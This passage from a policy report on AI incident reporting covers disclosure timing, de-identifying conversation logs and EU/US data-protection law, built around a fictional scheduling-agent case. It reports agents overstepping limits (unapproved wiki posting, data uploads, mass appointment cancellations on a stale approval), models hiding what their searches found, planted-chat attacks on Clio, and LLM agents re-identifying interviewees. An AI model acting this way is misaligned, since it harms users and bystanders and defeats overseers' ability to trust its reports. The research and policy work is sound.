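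Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that after the OpenAI case, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that no one had previously discovered or disclosed. This is the best evidence that delay does harm. Anthropic's staff could look for the configuration error there as soon as they had a reason to, and every week without that reason would have left more evaluations exposed. Nobody knows how many similar incidents remain unreported because, as Lemieux and Abouzeid note, the record consists of what organizations chose to disclose or outsiders happened to observe.

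Even a quick warning does not prevent every similar incident. Between July 25 and 28, days after OpenAI's announcement, the UK AI Security Institute ran evaluations in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had deliberately given those agents internet access, so a warning to check for accidental connections would not have helped.

Early publication also brought in outside expertise. Arnold and Llerena write that specialists analyzed the breach within days, and that many of the most useful questions came from employees at OpenAI and its competitors. They also argue that many incidents, including this one, could have more relaxed reporting deadlines so that firms can concentrate on containing the problem. They propose a simple notice first and a full report after the firm has resolved the incident. This approach would also support learning if the notice gave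 other developers enough information to check their own systems.

### When outsiders disclose first

A receiving body controls only its own publication date. Victims, outside researchers and journalists can reveal an incident at any time, and in 2026 they did so before the developer in at least two cases, including the Hugging Face breach.

On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had been almost unused for a decade. They rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI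 confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The company had signed an EU code of practice that set reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but the episode did not clearly fit either category.

Much of the coverage was about OpenAI's silence. A receiving body holding a confidential report of the incident would have faced the same criticism, and readers would have known that any de-identified record it published afterwards was about OpenAI.

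Even incidents with public traces can stay hidden for a long time. The six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September included two occasions, in October and January, when models uploaded data to public file-hosting services. OpenAI published these cases about eleven and eight months after they happened. It describes all six as behavior it observed in the previous six months, so it may not have noticed the October upload until spring. Other developers had to wait for OpenAI to detect the incidents and then publish them.

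Before choosing a delay, a receiving body should ask who outside the firm has evidence of the incident. In the fictional dental clinic case, the manager, the patient and every customer have some evidence. Delay protects the firm's anonymity much better when the incident is a near miss inside the firm, which is also the kind of incident that would otherwise never become public.

### How quickly lessons go out of date

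Developers replace their models so often that a record published after a long delay may describe a model that is no longer in use. If a firm releases a major model every two months, it will have released at least one newer model after a three-month delay and about six after a year. Engineers will learn little from the exact wording that confused a model nobody runs any more.

Lessons about the controls around a model stay useful longer than lessons about the model itself. An approval that never expires is dangerous whichever model uses it, and so is a test environment with an unnoticed internet connection. Delaying these lessons is harmful because new and more capable models keep running with the old controls. The body publishing the records could therefore release the lesson about controls early and withhold details about the model, which are usually the stronger clue to the firm's identity,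 until they no longer matter commercially.

### A schedule by audience and severity

No established standard sets delays by both audience and severity, so the schedule below is a proposal based on the reasoning above. Some of its periods come from SB 53 and SAFE. Each period starts on the day the firm discovers the incident.

| Severity | Affected parties | Receiving body | Other developers | Public |
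|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger continues | At once | 24 hours | 24 hours: the fault and how to guard against it | As soon as a warning would help people protect themselves |
| Harm or access to outside systems, now contained | At once | 4 business days | 2 weeks | 30 days |
| Near miss inside the firm | Usually none | 15 days | 1 month | Quarterly batch, 3 to 6 months later |

Other developers are the readers most likely to recognize the source, so an early warning to them should contain only the fault and the remedy. In July, "check whether your isolated evaluations can reach the internet" would have been enough. They might still have guessed who sent it, especially after Hugging Face's statement, but the warning would not have confirmed it.

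The receiving body should decide whether to extend a delay, since the reporting firm will nearly always prefer to wait. The body could allow more time for an unfinished repair, up to perhaps 90 days. If an outsider reveals the incident, the body should publish what it can immediately, because the delay no longer protects much. It should not confirm which firm reported the incident unless that firm agrees.

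Deadlines that start at discovery give firms a reason not to look for incidents. Matias and Zhang make a related argument that New York's law gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports less burdensome to file. The body could also ask firms to disclose in confidence when each incident occurred, so that it would notice if a firm regularly took months to discover its failures.

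Under this schedule, the developer in the dental clinic case would tell the clinic on March 3 and the receiving body by March 9. Other developers would hear by March 17 that approvals should expire and that safety rules can disappear when software shortens a conversation. The public would get the medium version of the record by April 2. Some customers could connect a record published that soon with the shutdown in March, and a quarterly batch would hide the firm better. But a patient has already been hurt, and other businesses that let agents manage their calendars need to know before summer.

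## Removing users' identities from conversation logs

Before a receiving body can publish the medium version of the dental clinic record, its investigators have to read the conversation attached to the original. They may also want to share it with other developers, who could learn more from it than from a summary. A conversation log contains the user's requests (prompts) and the model's replies (outputs). If the model is an agent, the log also contains tool calls, the commands it uses to search the web, open files or change a calendar. Most logs also contain personal details unrelated to the incident.

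### Why investigators need the whole log

A model's final answer may not show what it did. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested models that could search the web but had been told not to identify the people in interview transcripts. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it. One model ran eight searches, two of which contained the person's real name, and received eight pages naming that person. It then returned an empty list, so an investigator who saw only the list would conclude that the model had obeyed.

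In the dental clinic case, the agent's final message might have been "I've tidied up next week." A reader would need the prompt to see how vague the request was, and the tool calls to see that the agent reused an old approval.

### What a log reveals about users and other people

Suppose the manager's full request was this:

> I'm Marta Lind and I manage Harbour Dental in Port Ellery. I start chemo on Monday, so please tidy up next week. You can cancel Joe Farrow's check-up, because he drives the school bus and can't get away. My mobile is 555 0142.

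Ninety minutes later, the agent lost its rule to ask for approval first and reused the approval for Farrow's check-up to cancel 41 appointments. The log also contains the calendar tool's output, which lists each patient's name, telephone number and treatment.

The message reveals Lind's workplace, town and illness, as well as the workplace of Farrow, who never used the agent. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) notes that users often disclose other people's information, for example when they ask for help with an email or paste in source code. The tool's reply also exposes dozens of patients whose details Lind never typed.

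*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) measured how common such details are in ChatGPT histories from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model classified 1.24 million messages and labeled 34.5% of them as containing personal information. Of the messages with that label, 25% concerned work or education, 12% mood or personality, 11% location, 4% family and relationships, and 4% physical health. Another 2% contained account credentials.

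Zaman and Garimella then removed the messages in which users stated facts such as their age or gender, and asked the model to infer these from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. It mistook half of the women for men, often because they had asked about technical subjects. A single conversation will usually reveal less, because the model had whole histories. But when it got country or gender right, it typically needed only the first 5% of the history.

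### Five ways to clean a conversation

The table applies five methods to Lind's message, from weakest to strongest.

| Method | Result | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting names and numbers | "I'm [name] and I manage [business] in [town]. I start chemo on Monday, so please tidy up next week. You can cancel [name]'s check-up, because he drives the school bus and can't get away. My mobile is [number]." | Which patient the approval covered, because all the names now look alike |
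| Replacing them with codes | "I'm Person 1 and I manage Business 1 in Town 1. I start chemo on Monday, so please tidy up next week. You can cancel Person 2's check-up, because he drives the school bus and can't get away. My mobile is Number 1." | Mistakes caused by the names themselves, such as mixing up two similar surnames |
| Rewriting passages | "I manage a small business. I'm away from Monday, so please tidy up next week. You can cancel Person 2's appointment, because he can't make it." | Some of the exact words the model responded to |
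| Extracting the relevant turns | "Please tidy up next week. You can cancel Person 2's appointment", followed by the loss of the rule and the calendar command | The 90 minutes in between, which may contain another cause |
| Summarizing many chats | "Users asked agents to reorganize their calendars. Some agents reused old approvals." | The order of events in any one conversation |

Deletion is easy to automate. Programs such as Microsoft's Presidio use named-entity recognition to look for names, places, organizations and numbers. But they leave "chemo" and "the school bus" in place, and in a small town those details could be enough to identify both Lind and Farrow.

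Codes preserve the relationships between people. An investigator can see that Person 2's cancellation had approval and that the others did not. If someone keeps the key to the codes, the log is pseudonymized data, which data-protection law treats differently from anonymous data. A code that stays the same across conversations also lets readers link everything one person wrote. *WildChat* (2024), a public collection of more than a million chatbot conversations, removes personal identifiers, replaces users' IP addresses with codes, and gives locations only down to the state.

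An editor can also replace real names with realistic false ones, which keeps the text natural. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports a trial of 100 queries in which a Claude model tried to recover the original details from the edited messages and recovered none. This is a narrower test than whether a reader can identify the person, because someone could recognize the bus driver without recovering his name from the text.

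Rewriting hides such details, but it can make the failure harder to reproduce. If Lind's illness made the agent treat her request as urgent, a test with the rewritten message might not produce the same cancellations. The editor should leave the instruction, "tidy up next week", unchanged.

Extraction protects bystanders well because the editor can reduce the calendar tool's reply to "41 appointments cancelled". But the editor has to decide what caused the incident before choosing which turns are relevant. If Lind had written "stop asking me about every little thing" during the missing 90 minutes, that might explain the cancellations better than the lost rule.

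### Clio and what followed it

Anthropic built an early system for summarizing many chats, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe. It works as follows:

1. A Claude model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. Software groups conversations whose answers have similar meanings.
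3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model writes a title and short summary for each remaining group, and another model removes groups whose summaries still contain private information.
5. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

A minimum number of accounts is necessary because one person can have hundreds of conversations about the same thing. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size.

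Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 5,000 conversations. An automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the group summaries. Details that could identify a 15-person business counted as private, so the test should cover a place like Lind's clinic. The protection applies to what analysts see, but a few authorized staff can still open individual records.

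Clio can find problems that no single conversation reveals. Anthropic used it to uncover a network of automated accounts that were generating spam. But it could easily miss the dental clinic incident. If an investigator used Clio to sort conversations by what the user wanted, it would file Lind's under calendar management. To find the incident, the investigator would have to ask whether the agent did anything the user had not approved. Clio can also leave out some of the user's requests when it summarizes a long conversation on several topics. Reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate, and most of the errors were of this kind.

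Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to outsiders. In a 2026 pilot, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations and received only group descriptions and counts. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that a model required to name a problem in every conversation will always find one. A receiving body should therefore let the model answer "nothing notable".

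Anthropic also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the pilot's results, and they identified nobody. Annamalai and colleagues had more success with a different kind of attack on their own copy of Clio, in which they planted chats designed to make the system reveal what was in someone else's chat. A minimum group size gives little protection against this if the attacker wrote most of the chats in the group. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, the team learned the person's illness from up to 65% of the synthetic medical conversations they targeted.

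Anthropic considers such an attack impractical against its own system, because an outsider would not know what a study will ask or when it will sample conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could have that information. A receiving body that summarizes reports from the public would be easier to attack, since a few dozen planted reports could be a large share of the total. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that safeguards without a formal privacy guarantee will be enough, and name Urania as a system that has one. For a small collection of incidents, though, such a guarantee has the same problem with noise as published totals.

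### Identifying scientists from their interviews

The best-known test of redacted real AI conversations used transcripts from Anthropic Interviewer, a tool that interviews people about their use of AI. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 transcripts with some details redacted. The interviews were with 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 people in creative jobs and 125 scientists.

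Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, studied only the scientists. A model picked out the 24 interviews that discussed published work, and an AI agent searched the web for matching publications. Li linked six of the 24 interviews, about 5% of all the scientists' interviews, to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

The agent rated its confidence in the match "very high" for seven interviews. Li compared those transcripts with the matched publications, checking methods, results, timelines and team make-up. Li accepted six matches and rejected the seventh because the project described in the interview was probably still under review, although the agent had found earlier papers by what looked like the same team.

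These checks are careful, but Li had no list of participants to compare the results with. Some of the matches were theses, which have one author, but a paper with several authors only narrows the search to that group. Scientists are also unusually easy to find because they publish detailed accounts of their work under their own names. Ordinary users, such as clinic managers, don't do this, so the 25% is weak evidence about them. The risk to the scientists may still grow, since projects that were unpublished at the time of the interview will appear later.

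Anthropic told Li that the participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had assured people in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them. Before a body that collects incident records asks anyone for a log, it should decide whether it is promising anonymity or only offering redaction as a courtesy.

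Later studies of the same transcripts also found matches. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used an agent to try to identify 33 of the scientists. The agent named 11, and they judged nine of those correct, though they say nobody can fully verify the accuracy of either study. Wen and Li searched all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%.

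### How well automated anonymization works

To measure success properly, researchers need texts about people whose identities they already know. Wen and Li generated 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had revealed their identities on Reddit. They cleaned 143 of these in several ways and used them to test 12 model set-ups, most of which had web search.

| Treatment | Average share identified |
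|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking names | 62.0% |
| Masking names, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Removing passages that a trained model marked as identifying | 35.1% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34.2% |

At least one set-up still identified 85.3% of the people after name masking. The identification rates are higher than they would be for ordinary users, because Wen and Li chose transcripts of people whom at least one set-up had already identified and who were easy to find online, so the comparison between treatments is more informative. Adding false details worked best, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. An incident record also cannot contain invented facts about what happened.

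Blocking web search would not solve the problem. Three models with public weights identified between 15% and 28% of all 822 people from what they had learned in training.

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested cleaning methods on 53 of the real Anthropic interviews that an agent had matched. It also measured how much useful content each method kept, by checking whether a model could still connect facts about a person's background with what that person said. The ranges cover three attacking models.

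| Method | People identified, out of 53 | Useful content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite with brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting against a fixed list of eight personal attributes | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, which adds risky details specific to each transcript | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |

AURA, the researchers' own system, uses a model with web search to work out which details in a transcript could identify the speaker. It then masks those passages, writes several replacements and chooses the one that reveals least. Its results are promising, but all three models used to try to identify speakers were behind the frontier by late 2026, so stronger ones might identify more people. A method with a formal privacy guarantee prevented every identification at its strictest setting, but kept none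 of the useful content.

Knowing what to look for made a similar difference in *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which tested anonymization tools on synthetic texts that included chatbot conversations. It counted a person as identified if a model recovered something like a name or phone number, or enough other details to narrow the US population to fewer than five people. The repeated-rewriting method (Staab and colleagues, 2025) left 2% of people identifiable when it had the exact list of details to hide, and 56% when it had Presidio's general list.

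Krčo and colleagues compared tools that remove identifying details from text. After cleaning, models still identified an average of 44% of people when the details were stated plainly and 69% when they were written in unusual ways, such as slang or odd formatting. The tools barely helped when the details were only implied, with models identifying 28% of people after cleaning and 32% without it.

### A check before release

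The body should try to re-identify the people in the cleaned log by giving it to several current models with web search and asking who they are. It should test only the cleaned draft, because the search terms reach an outside company. Two of the five strongest set-ups in Wen and Li's test used models with public weights, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which the body could run without sending the log to a developer.

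The testers should read the model's searches as well as its answers, since it may find a name but leave it out of its answer. A refusal does not mean the log is safe. Krčo and colleagues found that GPT-5 often refused to guess, so they used an older model. Testers should take confident answers seriously, because with six of Wen and Li's set-ups, between 89% and 97% of the names given with high confidence were correct. Wrong names matter too, because a reader who repeats the test could blame a stranger.

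**A person should review rare details.** Models can search only what is online, but a neighbor may know that the town has only one school bus, and who drives it. The reviewer should look for unusual jobs, illnesses, family circumstances and events in the log, and consider who would recognize each one. If the body can contact the user safely, it should ask which details their colleagues would notice. The reviewer also needs to check details about everyone the user mentions and everyone who appears in tool outputs.

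**Record what was cut.** Investigators need to know where the published log differs from the original and whether a change could affect their conclusions. For Lind's conversation, the record might look like this:

| Passage | Treatment | Could it have affected the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the manager's absence | General wording | Possibly, by making the request seem urgent |
| Name of the patient whose cancellation had approval | One code throughout | Unlikely |
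| 90 minutes of other conversation | Deletion | Unknown; the reviewer found no instructions about appointments |
| The calendar tool's list of patients | A count | No, because it came after the cancellations |

The record must not give away what the editor removed. "Reason for absence" is safe, whereas "details of cancer treatment" would undo the edit.

### Why a cleaned log can still expose the developer

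Most of these methods are designed to hide people, so a log that no longer identifies Lind or her patients may still reveal the company whose agent she used. The model's replies keep their recognizable style, and the tool calls may still contain the names MemoryFold and BatchCalendar, which a program that searches for the names of people and places isn't designed to remove.

In the Imperial College audit, researchers could not identify any users, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project because the group's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy harm, because the link reveals nothing about an identifiable person or organization. It still plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially and make the descriptions less likely to repeat such wording. In an incident record, the same kind of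 clue would reveal a developer that had been promised anonymity.

A receiving body therefore needs to edit the log a second time to protect the firm. It can replace "BatchCalendar" with "a tool that changes many calendar entries at once", describe commands in plain language, and paraphrase the model's replies. This second edit removes evidence that the first one kept. Engineers at another company could no longer see exactly how the calendar command accepted an old approval, and they might need that detail to check their own product.

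If the body uses Claude to paraphrase the responses of another company's model, the published log may read like Claude's output, and readers could blame Anthropic for the other company's incident.

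## Meeting data-protection law when a report contains user data

Before sharing a conversation log, even a cleaned one, a developer has to check that the law allows it. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost any use of information about people, and it applies to developers based elsewhere if they offer their service to people in the EU. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal statute, restricts what communications providers may disclose. Because the GDPR protects people and not companies, it doesn't keep a developer's name out of a record, but it does protect employees who can be identified from the record, such as the engineer on weekend duty.

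### Is the log personal data?

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Under Recital 26, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, a person is identifiable if the holder of the data or anyone else could identify them by means they are reasonably likely to use, considering the cost, the time and the available technology. An AI agent matched scientists to their interviews quickly and cheaply, so this test is now easy to meet.

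Marta Lind's message to the scheduling agent contains her name and mobile number, so it is personal data. The log is harder to classify once an editor has replaced the names with codes and the developer has kept the key. The Court of Justice of the EU, the EU's highest court, ruled on data of this kind in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The case concerned the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the SRB had asked the former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without having told the writers that it might.

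Stalla-Bourdillon's *Between nuance and caution* explains that Deloitte received the comments without names. The SRB had removed duplicates and attached random 33-character codes, and Deloitte had no access to the data linking the codes to people. Some of the people who had written the comments complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. The case arose under the data-protection rules for those institutions, but the Court of Justice of the EU noted that those rules define personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR.

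The court held that pseudonymized data are not always personal data for everyone. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the writers in another way, such as by cross-checking the comments with other information. The court also held that a personal opinion relates to the person who expressed it, without any need to analyze the opinion's purpose or effect. Much of what people type to a chatbot would meet that part of the definition of personal data.

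Applied to Lind's log with the names coded, the ruling gives a different answer for each holder.

| Holder | Means of identifying Lind | Personal data? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The key and its account records | Yes |
| A research group without the key | The remaining details, such as her chemotherapy and the school bus | Only if those details are enough |
| An agency that can order the developer to name her | The details and its legal powers | Probably |
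| Readers of a published log | The details and local knowledge | Yes, if some readers could reasonably recognize her |

The third row follows from earlier cases the court cited, in which data were personal because the holder had a legal way to get the missing information from someone else. The session identifiers in some incident reports work much like the SRB's codes. A university that receives one may be unable to do anything with it, but an investigating authority could ask the developer to look up the conversation.

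The last row matters most for publication. The court said that data which are not personal for one recipient become personal if that recipient passes them to others who could reasonably identify someone. A receiving body that has correctly treated a log as anonymous internally therefore has to reassess the log before sharing it.

### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Information would not have been personal data for an organization that could not link it to a person merely because another organization could. This resembles the court's ruling, but the EDPB and EDPS (2026) argued that the change departed from the case law and would significantly narrow the definition, and they urged legislators to reject it.

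The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on October 21. The position keeps the current definition and adds an amendment on pseudonymization, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The European Parliament had not agreed its own position by then, and negotiations between the institutions cannot begin until it does. The campaign group noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analyzed more than 1,000 amendments to the Digital Omnibus's privacy provisions, so the final text could still change. For now, a reporting firm should apply the existing definition as the court reads it.

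### What permits the disclosure

If the log is personal data, the developer needs one of the legal grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR. For incident reports, the two most useful are a legal obligation and legitimate interests.

A **legal obligation** permits any disclosure needed to meet it. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report "relevant information" about serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. But Article 6 of the GDPR recognizes only obligations under EU or member state law, so a developer cannot use its duty to report to California under SB 53 as its ground for disclosure.

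**Legitimate interests** can cover voluntary sharing and reports that foreign law requires. The developer must identify a genuine interest, show that it needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and check that the user's interests do not outweigh its own. If the developer in the dental clinic case wanted to warn its rivals about approvals that never expire, preventing more mass cancellations would be a genuine interest. But a description of the fault would warn them just as well as the log, so sending the log would fail the second step. It would probably fail the third too, since Lind would be unlikely to expect competing companies to read about her chemotherapy.

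Coding the log can strengthen the developer's case for relying on legitimate interests, because a research group that cannot identify Lind poses less risk to her. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) advises that an assessment of legitimate interests should consider whether the data are personal in the recipient's hands. Lind can object to processing on this ground, and the developer must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue or needs the data for legal claims.

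**Sensitive data** have stricter rules. Article 9 prohibits the use of information about health, religion, sexual orientation, political opinions and certain other subjects unless one of its exceptions applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, legal claims and substantial public interests that EU or national law recognizes, but not legitimate interests. Lind could consent to disclosing her own illness, but not Joe Farrow's check-up or the other patients' treatments. The developer should delete those details unless readers need them to understand the incident.

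The developer may not be free to decide alone whether to share the data. If the clinic pays for the agent and controls how the agent uses patients' details, the clinic is normally the *controller* and the developer its *processor*, which may use the data only on the clinic's instructions. A processor that sends the calendar to a safety exchange for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal ground. In Germany, criminal law also imposes a duty of professional secrecy on dentists and those who assist them. Contracts with business customers should therefore state what the developer may do with logs after an incident.

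### How much to send, how long to keep it and whom to tell

The GDPR requires the developer to process only the personal data it needs for its purpose and to keep that data no longer than necessary. Article 78 of the AI Act sets similar limits on the authorities that receive the data.

| Question | The developer, under the GDPR | The authorities, under Article 78 |
|---|---|---|
| How much? | Only what the purpose requires | They may request only what is strictly necessary to assess the risk and use their powers |
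| How long? | Until the purpose no longer requires it | They must delete data once they no longer need them |
| Who may know? | Users must be told who will receive their data | They must protect trade secrets, confidential business information, investigations and public security |
| May it go abroad? | Yes, with a legal basis for the transfer | They may share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to adequate confidentiality |

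Most of the interests Article 78 protects are those of the firm and the state. It makes the firm's report confidential but not anonymous. It does not require the authorities to remove users' names from their files, which is a matter for data-protection law.

In September 2025, the Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents and a reporting template for Article 73, which applies to high-risk AI systems such as those that screen job applicants. EU legislators reached a deal on May 7, 2026 that changed when the high-risk rules take effect, according to Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026). Frontier developers' reports about their models come under Article 55 instead. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models adds detail to that duty and lets signatories redact their reports where other EU law requires it. The redactions would include Lind's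 details, unless the AI Office needed them.

**Developers must tell users early who may receive their data.** In *EDPS v SRB*, the court assessed the duty to inform people from the SRB's viewpoint when it collected the comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify anyone. A developer that expects to share coded logs with an incident exchange should therefore say so in its privacy notice before users enter any data. Adding the exchange later would not correct the notice that earlier users saw. The GDPR has a separate rule for people like Farrow, whose details the developer did not collect from them. The developer must notify them within a month at most, unless an exception applies, such as disproportionate effort.

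**Transfers outside the EU** need a further legal basis. The developer can rely on a Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately, on safeguards such as standard contract terms, or on a narrow exception. The Commission's decision for the US covers only organizations that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which state agencies cannot do. For a one-off transfer about a few people, a developer may be able to rely on its own compelling legitimate interests, but it must then inform the data-protection authority and the people concerned.

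*EDPS v SRB* may make some transfers easier. Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers* emphasizes that the status of coded data depends on what the recipient can do with them. But the log is still personal data for the developer that sends it, and the ruling did not settle whether the sender's or the recipient's viewpoint counts for transfers. A developer that relies on the foreign recipient's viewpoint takes a legal risk it could avoid by leaving out the personal details.

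### What the Stored Communications Act restricts

Under the US Stored Communications Act, the rules for a disclosure depend on whether the company is a covered provider and whether it is disclosing the contents of a communication, regardless of whom the communication is about. Congress passed the Act because the Constitution's protection against government searches might not extend to messages that a company stores, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022).

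Section 2702 forbids covered providers that serve the public from knowingly disclosing contents to any person or entity, including rival developers, private exchanges and the government. The ban on disclosing other customer records, such as account names and login times, applies only to disclosure to government bodies. A developer could therefore be free to tell a private exchange when a conversation took place but not what the user wrote.

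Several exceptions could apply to an incident.

| Exception | Use for an incident report |
|---|---|
| The user consents | The safest, though a general clause in the terms of service may not be enough |
| The provider is protecting its own rights or property | Possibly for an attack on the developer's systems, but hardly for harm to a clinic |
| An emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure to a government body without delay | Only while the danger continues |
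| The provider came across the contents inadvertently and they appear to concern a crime | Disclosure to law enforcement only, and doubtful if the developer was scanning for such content |

The government can also compel disclosure, typically with a warrant. None of the exceptions mentions state incident-reporting laws or de-identified contents. The omission of de-identified contents matters because the act defines "contents" to include information about a message's "substance, purport, or meaning", so even a paraphrase such as "the user asked the agent to tidy a calendar" might count as contents.

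### Does the act cover chatbots?

The act covers electronic communication services, which let people send and receive messages, and remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. Congress wrote these categories in 1986 with early email and rented computers in mind, and courts have not yet settled where chatbots fit.

Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the act covers both prompts and responses. She writes that courts have treated exchanges between a person and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, even though only a computer is at the other end, and have also treated search queries as contents. She cites Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who find support for this view in the act's legislative history. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that a panel of lawyers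 also thought many chatbots were probably covered.

The federal government may agree. Pfefferkorn points to a warrant in which a Homeland Security agent sought a ChatGPT user's data and cited the act, though she concedes that the agent may have copied a standard form for email. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to xAI's Grok, but the document is sealed, so outsiders can't check which law the FBI relied on.

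One objection rests on the wording of section 2702, which Justia reproduces. The rule for remote computing services applies if the provider holds the contents "solely" to provide storage or processing and has no authority to access them for other services. Many developers also use conversations to train models or study how people use the models, so the rule may not cover them. In 2024, a California appeals court accepted a similar argument about Snap and Meta, holding that the act did not protect content the companies could use for their own business purposes. The state's Supreme Court agreed to review the case. Critics of the ruling point out in Lawfare that Congress defined the covered providers broadly so that the act would outlast the technology of 1986.

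Another objection is that the developer may be the intended recipient of a prompt, and the act lets an intended recipient consent to disclosure. If Lind addressed her message to the developer, the developer could arguably consent to its own disclosure of the message, and the act would hardly restrict it. If the developer merely processed the message for her, it needs her consent. Pfefferkorn's comparison with websites does not settle whether the developer is a recipient, because a website's operator can also be a party to what visitors send it.

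Until courts decide whether the act applies, a developer has good reason to behave as if it does. OpenAI's policy, as Pfefferkorn quotes it, is to give law enforcement user content only in response to "a valid warrant or equivalent". A developer with such a policy would look inconsistent if it attached the same content to a voluntary incident report. xAI's policy is looser and also mentions subpoenas and court orders.

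### California's rules on de-identified data and public records

California's Consumer Privacy Act has its own definition of deidentified information. A business must not reasonably be able to use the information to infer anything about a particular consumer or link it to one. The business must also do all of the following:

- take reasonable measures to keep the information from being associated with a person or household
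- publicly commit not to re-identify it, except to test its own methods
- bind every recipient by contract to the same rules.

The contract requirement works for an exchange with a fixed membership, where a developer can share a cleaned log with five rivals under a contract that forbids them to try to identify the user. It is hard to reconcile with publication, because people who download the log from a website sign no contract. The act also protects only California residents, so it would not help Lind if she lived in Germany.

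Public-records law determines whether the public can obtain a report once an agency has it. SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents, so a journalist cannot get them from Cal OES with an ordinary records request. But the exemption does not stop Cal OES from passing a report to the federal government, where a different records law applies, with exemptions for confidential business information and personal privacy. Nor does it generally protect reports from court orders. Because SB 53 refers to critical safety incidents, the exemption may not cover a voluntary report about something less serious. The agency might then have to rely on California's general exemptions, one of which covers medical and similar files if disclosing them would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy.

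### One report under both systems

Suppose Lind's clinic is on the German coast, and the developer, which is in California, wants to report the cancelled appointments to both the AI Office and Cal OES. The incident is far too small for SB 53 to require a report, so the one to Cal OES is voluntary.

| Step | Report to the AI Office | Report to Cal OES |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a duty to report? | Yes, if the model has systemic risk and the patient's infection counts as serious harm to health | No |
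| Which GDPR ground applies? | Legal obligation, for the information the report needs | Legitimate interests |
| May it include health details? | Only under an Article 9 exception | Only under an Article 9 exception |
| Is there a transfer out of the EU? | No | Yes, if the report contains personal data |
| Does the Stored Communications Act restrict it? | Yes, if it covers the agent | Yes, if it covers the agent |
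| Who can see it later? | Article 78 limits disclosure | The SB 53 exemption may not apply |

In the fifth row, EU and American law may conflict. The American act would protect Lind even though she lives abroad, because a federal appeals court held in 2011 that it covers foreign citizens' messages stored in the US. The act has no exception for a duty under EU law. If the AI Office asked for the conversation, EU law could require the developer to provide it and American law could forbid it.

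The developer can avoid most of these problems by leaving the conversation out. Both agencies could receive the following:

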